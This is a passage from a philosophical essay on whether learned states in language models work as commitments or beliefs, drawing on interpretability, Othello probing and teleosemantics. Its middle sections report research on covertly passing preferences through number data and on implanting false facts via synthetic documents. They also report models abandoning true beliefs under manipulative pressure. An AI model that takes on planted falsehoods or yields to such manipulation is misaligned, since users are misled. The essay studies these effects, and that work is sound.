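Blank and colleagues tested this account by changing the models' activity. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset a trained student's activity along the direction it had learned, more than half of the preference disappeared. The direction from the OLMo family of models also didn't help predict numbers from the Qwen family, which supports the idea that the link between animals and numbers is specific to each network.

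A shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained roughly 50,000 students, all from small models with the same design and training text. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
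| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the percentage-point rise in the probability of the chosen animal. Even in the last row, far more students beat every control than would be expected by chance, though the typical gain was small. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In a second family of models, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the training text.

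*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required because ordinary training doesn't lead separate networks to form the same links between preferences and numbers. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does. They also found that a shared start isn't enough. Early in pretraining, little of the preference passed from teacher to student, even when both came from the same weights. The same models passed on much more of it at a later stage, so the transfer also depended on something that developed during training.

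The resulting preference can be very fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same background instructions as in training, which called it Qwen, but in 19.9% when the instructions called it ChatGPT. The preference's origin doesn't disqualify it as a commitment in the working sense, but its dependence on the model's name does, because a commitment has to withstand irrelevant pressure.

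### Why dependence on the seed does not make a state idle

The 100 BERT copies gave different answers to the same questions about doctors and lawyers. They had the same design and the same pretraining, and a classifier of this kind picks the label with the highest score without any random draw. Only the random choices in training differed, so the spread from 0% to 66.2% is evidence that some of the states those choices produced in the weights affected the answers, though it doesn't identify which ones.

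When networks with different weights give the same answers, the parts that differ may still help produce those answers, as the units with opposite signs did in the two toy networks.

For many states, another seed would have changed only the details. The two networks that both affirm that the Earth is round were trained on text that repeats this so often that a new seed would very probably have led to the same answer through different weights. Chance determined which weights each network has, but the text largely determined that it would treat the Earth as round. The objection from chance assumes that another seed would have produced another state. This is relevant to what a network is committed to only if "state" means whatever leads the network to treat the Earth as round, rather than a particular set of weights, and in that sense the assumption is often false.

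## How to test whether a learned state works as a commitment

Researchers have to test a state directly to find out whether it is a commitment. The differences between the 100 BERT copies didn't show this for any particular state. If a state is a network's commitment to the Earth being round, it should carry that information, and changing it should change what the network writes. It should also affect answers on other subjects, such as flight routes, and persist under pressure that has no bearing on the Earth's shape. Researchers can check all of this without knowing how the state arose.

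Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They look inside the model because some of the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. An economist who wants to know how confident someone is of rain can ask for a probability x, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it stays dry. If the person's real confidence is p, the payment they can expect is:

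p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

This is highest when x equals p, so it pays to be honest. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about it if it could. But researchers with access to a model can see all its weights and activity, change them precisely and start again from the same state, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

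Accuracy means that the state should mark true sentences as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, beliefs would not help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers often check this with a probe, a separate program that learns to predict something from a network's internal activity. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that distinguished true from false sentences about common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently been detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

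A test of coherence would have exposed the problem. If a state marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false and any rewording as true. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same result as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The same method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence isn't enough either, because other properties are nearly as coherent as truth. A probe that detected what most Westerners believe would pass many of the same tests.

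Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This standard is partly for the researchers' benefit. A network could track truth differently for each subject, but then it would be hard to find out what it believed about a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence that current models fall short of this standard, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

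A model uses a state when it relies on it, in a way that suits a belief, to work out what to write. One example is a question about leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should choose the umbrella. If a researcher changes that mark to false and the model then chooses the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state.

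Not all of these standards are conditions for being a commitment. The network that relies on the story about the Great Wall and the Moon has a false commitment, so accuracy can't be a condition on every commitment, though it can help a researcher find the right way to read a network's states. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs for practical reasons and hope to extend the method to systematic errors. Use is a condition, because reliance is part of the working definition. The definition also includes stability under irrelevant pressure, which their standards don't cover. They think some stability within a conversation may be a reasonable requirement but leave the question open.

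### Reading a state and changing it

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, anyone could read the fact from the idle unit in the toy network, although the unit had no effect on the output.

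To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else in the system stays fixed. Biologists apply the same idea when they disable a gene to find out what it does. In a neural network, the researcher can overwrite part of the activity halfway through a calculation and let the remaining layers finish.

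The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, starting from random weights, to predict the next move in a list of moves. They didn't give it the rules or any information about the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

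Memory alone could not explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On a test that included games with that opening, still only 0.02% of the copy's predictions were illegal.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The best probe on the trained network was wrong 1.7% of the time, but probes on a network with random weights were wrong only about 26% of the time, because even a random network passes on some information about the moves it receives, much as the pond does about the letters. The 1.7% should therefore be compared with 26%.

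A probe may also fail because it tests for the information in the wrong form. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted amounts of activity, never had an error below 20% on the trained network, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same trained network.

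For the intervention, suppose that square E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to treat it as black. Let x be the network's activity and L the probe's error when someone compares its reading with the altered board. The researcher repeatedly applies:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here α is a small step size. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the activity instead of the weights. A single change was not enough, because later layers partly restored the original colour from information about earlier moves, so Li and colleagues repeated the change in each following layer.

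They did this for 2,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, for instance, they took the top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Half of the positions could arise in a real game. For these, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions scored against the altered board. The other half could never arise through legal play, so they can't have appeared in the network's training data. For these, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

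This is good evidence that the network uses the state. The new predictions matched the rules for a board that differed in one square, so the intervention did more than disturb the output. The result also counts against the objection from chance, since the network started from random weights and still came to use the state it learned in training. Other networks seem to learn the board too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven kinds of language model trained on the game learned very similar board features.

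The network's state for square E6 is not yet a commitment. It lasts for part of one game, and nobody tested whether it would survive attempts at persuasion. It is harder to test whether a model uses beliefs expressed in ordinary language, because it is less clear what the model should do after researchers change one. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same true belief and write opposite things. They cite experiments in which researchers reversed the states that seemed to mark truth and checked whether a model then got worse at labelling statements such as "Paris is in France" as true or false. Those experiments test use in one task, and no comprehensive test across many tasks exists yet.

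### Networks that have learned nothing

The best evidence for doubting these methods comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models. Heap's team applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, to trained models and to models with random weights. Some of the random models had never been trained. In others, the researchers had replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

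The features were scored automatically. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation, such as "words about frequency". A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages had activated the feature. If the explanation is good, these judgements should be right more often than chance.

In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared. In the smallest models, features from trained networks scored better. So a neat label on a feature doesn't prove that the network learned anything, let alone that it has a commitment.

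The features themselves were different, however. Most of those in random networks responded to one word or a handful of words, and Heap and colleagues measured this with a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word i. A feature that responds only to "often" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained networks, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in random networks.

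A random network can produce simple features because text already has structure. Most words are rare, and a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so a tool can easily find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this structure or even sharpen it, but they haven't established which effect matters more. Their conclusion is about the scores, and they don't claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless. They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello.

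The random networks also show why evidence of use has to be specific. Changing a feature in a random network will usually change the output, because the output depends on the activity as a whole, but the network predicts words very badly both before and after the change. A change in output therefore shows only that the state has some effect. For the state to count as belief-like, the effect must also suit what the state is supposed to be about, as the new moves suited the altered Othello board.

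Heap's random networks had only their random starting weights, whereas training corrects a network's weights many thousands of times. The difference in entropy is evidence that these corrections matter, so none of this supports the claim that a trained state has no effect because it started from random weights.

### Implanting a false fact

Another way to study a commitment is to try to create one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in language models and tested whether the models treated them like ordinary knowledge. The facts varied in plausibility:

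- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that could easily have happened, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance rather than the square

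They compared three ways to implant a fact. The simplest was to put it in the instructions the model receives before a conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions of these instructions and used the best one. Another way was to edit particular weights to replace one claim with another, such as changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, imitates how a model acquires knowledge in pretraining. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true. A language model used this description to produce 40,000 documents, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. The researchers then finetuned the model under test on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't mention the fact in every conversation.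 Most of the tests used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights.

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts.

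| Method | Used in related tasks | Withstood challenges | Probe read it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Editing weights | Rarely | Rarely | Not reliably |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, less so for obvious falsehoods | Usually, except for obvious falsehoods | Usually, except for obvious falsehoods |

The results for instructions show why one test isn't enough. A model with the false temperature in its instructions used it in recipes and code, and an ordinary probe classified the claim as true. But the model often dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. It relied on the instructions only while nobody objected, which isn't the kind of reliance a commitment requires.

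Tests of some facts learned from synthetic documents also gave mixed results. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Asking whether this model "really" believes the law is unlikely to produce a useful answer. The model has at most a partial commitment, because it relies on the law in one kind of task and rejects it in another.

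More reasoning had little effect on firmly learned facts. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to see whether it could classify the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The ones it missed had been implanted with synthetic documents and were the most plausible, including all the recent events and three of the five earlier events. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily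 mean the model disbelieves what was implanted. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style.

The working definition separates challenges that give a model a reason to revise its belief from those that don't, but the robustness test mixes them. Telling a model to use common sense gives it no new information about cakes, whereas the opponent in the four-turn debate pointed out real contradictions, which are a reason to reconsider. A model that keeps a false belief despite good arguments is persistent, but it also fails, to some extent, to revise for reasons. High scores in the debate are therefore evidence of a firm state, but weaker evidence of a commitment under the working definition.

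In these experiments the researchers chose the fact and arranged the training, so the model didn't learn it by accident. The results still ranged from a firm, general belief to a claim the model abandoned when questioned. Deliberately editing the weights produced less of a commitment than training on thousands of documents did, judging by how the model behaved afterward.

However, training history can matter to the evidence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. On simple questions about facts that were not in its training, the model answered as if the fact were true, without mentioning where it came from, 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Under pushback, it stuck to these facts less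 well than models that had each learned one fact from synthetic documents.

The researchers then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the markers. Its scores rose, but the training rewarded something close to what the scores measured, so Sutradhar and Roger caution that the higher scores may not mean deeper belief. They also checked the model's internal activity for signs of words such as "false" and "mistaken" while it wrote. The original model showed these signs when it dealt with a false fact, and the trained models mostly did not. This is some independent support for deeper belief, though it would be stronger if changing this internal activity had also changed the answers.

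### Pressure without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put language models under longer and more hostile pressure. They call a belief core if giving it up would force changes to many other beliefs. Hinge commitments are the extreme case, the certainties that people take for granted when they inquire into anything else. A person can be certain of something that isn't core. Someone may be sure what they had for breakfast, but few of their other beliefs would change if they were wrong.

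They tested five propositions: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. For each model and proposition, they ran the conversation five times, with up to 20 turns per run and a different form of pressure in each turn. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in any of the five runs, but not if it admitted uncertainty while continuing to affirm the truth.

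The user also applied social pressure, claiming to be the model's friend or partner and demanding trust as a condition of the relationship. The older models gave in, typically within three to eight turns. One of the DeepSeek models replied that the Earth is flat and that there was just the two of them now, after the user asked it to put down its training data "like a shield".

Some of the newer models resisted these appeals. They identified the manipulation and kept to their answer even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way when the user instead argued that their confidence was only a product of training, and that they would have affirmed the opposite just as firmly if the training text had said it. The user added that they had no independent way to check their own reasoning, and so no right to reject any particular claim. Models that accepted the general point about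 their confidence often then withdrew the particular fact. When a model still held out, the user criticised the way it argued, for instance by accusing it of always conceding a little and then changing the subject. Sokol and colleagues eventually found a way to make every model give in.

A model that yields to an offer of friendship has clearly failed to withstand irrelevant pressure. The sceptical argument is harder to classify. It resembles the objection from chance, but appeals to the training text instead of the seed. This makes it somewhat stronger, because a model trained on false text would probably say false things. But the user gave no reason to think that the text was wrong about the Earth or arithmetic. People can face the same challenge about beliefs from their upbringing, and philosophers disagree about whether they should yield to it.

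How much the results count against commitments depends on the scoring. Suppose that a model gives way in a proportion q of conversations and that the runs are independent. The chance that it gives way at least once in five runs is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵

If q is 10%, this comes to about 41%, and if q is 20%, about 67%. A model that kept its position in four conversations out of five would probably be recorded as having given way. The study doesn't report how often each model gave way, and it groups endorsing a falsehood with suspending judgement, which is a much smaller change. It also has no comparison with trivial facts, so it can't show whether the models protected important beliefs more than unimportant ones. Sokol and colleagues claim only that the models did not protect these five beliefs in every case.

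A model might also play along without changing its position. After GPT-4o agreed to say that the Earth is flat, it described a sun that circled overhead like a lamp on a ceiling. This could mean that the claim had spread to its other answers, or that it had started telling a story. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that unmarked pretence could remain. They suggest that future studies check whether a model's internal state changes when it gives in. If its state about the Earth's shape stayed the same and still guided its answers about flight routes, the model would have said that the Earth is flat without relying on that claim.

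Sokol and colleagues also had no human participants. They predict that people would more often keep their belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the sceptic, but this is untested. Developers have also released newer models since February 2026, and Anthropic has described training one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, on data that targets excessive agreement under pushback.

Such training raises the question of whether deliberately instilled resistance can be real. Sokol and colleagues argue that the stage of training that produced a commitment does not determine how it functions, so a commitment from posttraining could be as central to a model as one from pretraining. They look at whether the resistance extends to forms of pressure, and to propositions, that the training didn't cover. A model that defended its view of the Earth's shape only against arguments it had practised would have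 a narrow defence. If it also held that view against unfamiliar arguments, the training would have produced the kind of persistence that a commitment needs.

### When no answer exists in advance

Asking a model the same question many times can show whether it had settled on an answer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds described a well-known case in *Role play with large language models* (2023). In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a language model plays the first role, it says that it has thought of something, answers the questions, and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits its answers.

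If the user then regenerates the model's last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. A person playing fairly would name the same object each time, but the model had not chosen an object when it gave those replies. If the replies have established that the object is alive, small and furry, then a mouse, a hamster and a squirrel all fit, and a random draw decides which one the model names, as with the secret number from 1 to 10.

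Later tests of this kind have had similar results. In 2025, Huang and colleagues gave seventeen language models several tasks, including a number-guessing game, that required them to keep something in mind without writing it down. They found contradictory answers across four families of models.

Identical answers would not prove that the model had made a choice either. A better test would be to change whatever state seems to hold the number and check whether the answers to questions such as "Is it even?" change to match.

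A reasoning model writes out its working before it replies, so it can record its choice in the game. It might write "I'll choose a piano" in its working and then tell the user that it is ready. If the system keeps the working for later turns, the model produces each later reply from text that includes the choice, and repeated samples of the last answer should nearly always give "piano". Some systems delete the working after each reply, which leaves the model with no record of its choice. If the system keeps the working, a researcher can change "piano" to "lemon" in it and ask whether the object is bigger than a shoebox. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model was relying on the recorded choice.

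If a model answers that the Earth is round on every repeat, in whatever words, and its answers about ships and flight routes agree, then its weights determined this answer before the program sampled any tokens. The object in twenty questions is not fixed in advance in this way.

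## Theories on which history fixes what a state is about

Some philosophers hold that a state's history determines what the state is about, or whether it is about anything. On this view, history matters even when tests show that a network relies on the state. If they are right, two networks with identical weights could have different commitments, or one of them might have no commitment to anything in particular.

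Some everyday cases support this view. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not of her sister, although it looks equally like both. It is a picture of her because she was the one in front of the camera, and nobody could discover that by examining the photograph.

### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

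Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house" either, because he never learned the word in a setting that would give it that meaning.

Davidson's Swampman argument was about learning and past contact with the world, and did not appeal to evolution. Later philosophers used Swampman as an objection to theories that do. Many of them find it obvious that Swampman thinks, and conclude that any theory that denies this must be wrong.

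### How a history makes room for mistakes

Any theory of content has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Since both cats and crumpled paper cause this state, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake.

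Biological functions provide the missing standard. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a gland that can't do so is faulty. On the most common account, this standard comes from the past, since it can't come from what the faulty gland does now. People have pineal glands because earlier glands secreted melatonin, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart's thumping sound is a side effect rather than a function, because the sound isn't why hearts spread.

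Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content through functions, usually of this historical kind. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that it explains error better than its rivals but has the drawback of making an organism's past affect the content of its present thoughts.

Ruth Millikan's version starts from whatever uses the representation. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. Many splashes could be false alarms, as long as enough were accurate for diving to be worthwhile. Similarly, a frog has a visual state that makes it snap at small, dark, moving things. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state means frog food is there, and a frog that snaps at a lead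 pellet has made a mistake.

David Papineau starts from desires. The desire for food has the function of getting us food, because natural selection favoured it for that effect. A belief is true if the action it prompts would satisfy the desire behind that action. If hunger and a belief together lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, since otherwise the trip would not satisfy the hunger.

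Fred Dretske bases his theory of representation on information. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else rings doorbells. If squirrels started to ring them too, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. In his theory, a state represents something if it has acquired the function of indicating it. A state can acquire this function through learning, when an animal's brain comes to use the state to control a movement because of what the state indicates.

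On all three theories, Swampman's states have no content when he first appears. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of his states exists because of anything that it or earlier states like it did. Even his heart does not yet have the function of pumping blood. But if one of his states makes him reach for a cup, and his brain strengthens the connection because he gets a drink, a theory that counts learning can allow that the state is acquiring a function. How soon it would have content depends on how much learning the theory requires.

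### Theories that need no history

If Swampman is standing in water and steps onto the bank, the natural explanation is that he wants to be dry and believes the bank is dry. The same explanation would have worked for Davidson, and Swampman's brain is in the same state as Davidson's was.

Functional-role theories hold that a state's content depends on its functional role. Swampman's states have the same roles as Davidson's, which supports giving them the same content. Success semantics, one such theory, defines a belief as true when the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires. Swampman's belief about the bank is true if stepping there would leave him dry, and false if the bank is under an inch of water. This theory allows for mistakes without a history, so the possibility of error does not by itself prove that content depends on history.

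The main difficulty for functional-role theories is that one role may fit several contents. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss the word "and". One might say that a system means "and" by a symbol if it follows this pattern:

| A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this pattern, the result is 1 only when A and B are both 1. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this is the pattern for "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the result is false only when A and B are both false, which is the pattern for "or". An electrical circuit that follows the pattern might also only be switching between high and low voltage.

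A functional-role theorist can also count the state's causes and effects outside the system. For example, the weather may cause a belief about rain, which leads someone to pick up an umbrella. Swampman is disposed to respond in the same ways. Including these outside causes and effects narrows down the possible contents, but Millière and Buckner note a further problem. If a concept's meaning depends on its connections with all the others, changing one belief might change the meaning of everything else a person thinks.

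Interpretationists instead hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it gives the best explanation of what it does. Anyone who could interpret Davidson could interpret Swampman in exactly the same way, so interpretationism requires no history. Davidson was a leading interpretationist, but he still required one.

### Do freak cases count?

Teleosemanticists have a reply to the intuition that Swampman thinks. We recognise water by its look and taste, but chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid that looked and tasted the same but consisted of something else would not be water. They take teleosemantics to be a similar discovery about what representation is, not an account of how we ordinarily use the word. On this view, Swampman only resembles things that represent, as the imaginary liquid only resembles water. Papineau therefore says in *The Status of Teleosemantics,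 or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection".

In 2020 Peter Schulte objected to comparing a representation's selection history with water's being H₂O. Being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does. A selection history doesn't explain what a representation now does in the same way, because Swampman's states do the same things without one. Everything that actually represents may have such a history without the history being what makes it represent, just as water covers 71% of the Earth without that being what makes it water.

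Papineau has since answered that a swallow's structure explains how it catches insects, but not why swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths. They share these features because selection favoured the same abilities in each. Systems that represent also share features, such as recognising one thing from many angles and adjusting their responses through learning. Papineau thinks a shared kind of selection explains why these features occur together, and that this makes selection part of what representation is.

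This seems a good reason for biologists to group representations by their history, but it is less clear that it settles what to say about a system with all the usual features and a different past. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, argues that the reply misses another use of the story. Swampman can illustrate how scientists reason about representation, and an illustration need not be realistic or an example of a scientific kind.

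A similar problem arises in ordinary animals if only natural selection can provide the history that gives a state content. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new visual state that leads it to food. The state has no content in this animal, because selection has not yet acted on the mutation. Its descendants could have exactly the same state and use it in the same way, and theirs would have content once selection had acted on the mutation.

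### If content lies in the past, what does it do?

Another, more awkward problem for historical theories is that once we know a network's final weights, its training history adds no information about its output. If a state's content depends on that history, then knowing the content adds no information about the output either.

The state can still affect the output, because it is part of how the network runs. But it seems to make no difference whether the state is about the Earth, something else or nothing. Swampman raises the same worry, because if he has no thoughts but moves exactly as Davidson would, the content of Davidson's thoughts seems to play no part in moving Davidson. Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

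In 1988 Dretske answered by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a switch and starts the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets off the process on this occasion. The structuring cause is the electrician's work in connecting the strip to the furnace, which explains why a drop in temperature starts the furnace rather than doing something else. The electrician chose the strip because its bending indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps to explain why its bending starts the furnace.

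Learning can connect an internal state to behaviour without anyone wiring the two together. A blue jay that vomits after eating a monarch butterfly starts to avoid butterflies that look like it. The jay's brain connects a certain visual state to avoidance because that state occurred when the jay ate the monarch. On Dretske's account, what the state indicated in the past is a structuring cause of the jay's later behaviour, and the sight of another butterfly is the triggering cause.

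The toy network from earlier shows how this could work in training. Its unit z is +1 or −1, and its output is σ(wz), where w is the weight from z to the output. Suppose that w starts at zero, so the output is 0.5 whatever z does, and that the fact holds in half of the training examples. Let r be the share of examples in which z is right, meaning that it is +1 when the fact holds and −1 when it doesn't. An example in which z is right pushes w up by η/2, where η is the step size, and an example in which z is wrong pushes it down by the same amount. The average first correction is therefore:

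η · [r/2 − (1 − r)/2] = η(r − ½)

If z is right 90% of the time, w rises by 0.4η. If z is right half the time, it carries no information about the fact, and w doesn't change on average. So z now affects the output because of how well it indicated the fact during training. After training, the weight produces the same output even if z stops indicating anything.

Critics object that Dretske's appeal to what the state indicated in the past explains how the connection formed, but not whether content helps to cause what the jay does today. Dretske replied that behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state produces a movement, not just the movement, so whatever explains why the state produces that movement explains the behaviour. This helps, but the present state still has its effect through its physical properties, and the past indication belonged to earlier states.

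His answer also doesn't cover every contentful state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske eventually allowed that innate states have content but still required learning for content that explains behaviour. A frog's inborn visual state could then represent something without that content explaining why the frog snaps. New beliefs are also hard for his answer to handle. Someone who reads that the library closes early today and leaves at once has only just formed that belief, so past learning can't have connected it to leaving. The explanation would have to come from the history of the belief's parts, such as the person's concepts of libraries and closing times.

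Under Dretske's distinction, a state's historical content helps explain how the state came to have its effects, but it doesn't add another effect. A commitment in the working sense doesn't need that added effect, because what it requires is that the system rely on the state, and an intervention can show that it does.

### Training as a history of selection

Training gives a neural network a history that Swampman lacks, even though the network starts from random weights. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this history meets the requirements of teleosemantics. Training keeps what lowers error. Its corrections aren't random, as mutations are, but they think this doesn't matter because there is a clear sense of success and failure in both training and natural selection.

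Another difference is that natural selection works on populations, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Justin Garson that would help here, which counts a process as selection if it keeps some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. A brain that keeps useful connections and loses others would then be selecting among them.

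The definition must not be too broad, though. Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and the current explains why he is still gripping, so Wright's definition makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Wright later required the effect to be a benefit of some kind. When a network is trained, the obvious candidate for this benefit is lower error, but developers decide what counts as an error, so some of the network's functions may come partly from their intentions.

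On this view, a weight's history depends on more than whether it began at random, since all weights did. In the toy network, training shaped the weight w, which grew from zero because z indicated the fact.

Other weights may start at a useful value by luck, and training may then keep them there. Suppose that v is such a weight and v* is its best value. Close to v*, the program's correction is approximately:

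−ηk(v − v*)

Here k measures how sharply the error rises as v moves away from v*. If ηk is 0.1 and something pushes v 0.2 away from v*, the gap shrinks by a tenth with each correction and is about 0.02 after 20 corrections. The weight arose by chance, but training holds it in place because of what the weight does. The lottery ticket experiments suggest that some weights are useful from the outset, though training usually still changes them.

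A random weight that affects nothing also keeps its value, but its k is zero, so this correction won't bring it back if something moves it. (Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which makes an unused weight drift towards zero.) A researcher could tell the two apart by moving each weight during training and watching whether it returns. The unused weight has no function on a historical theory and no role on a functional one, so both sides would agree that it has no content.

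If nothing disturbs a useful weight, training never has to correct it. A similar problem arises in biology when a trait stops varying for a time, because selection needs variation to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by Peter Schwartz that the trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. The same rule would cover a starting weight that was useful by chance and that training had begun to maintain, but not one that had never been through training.

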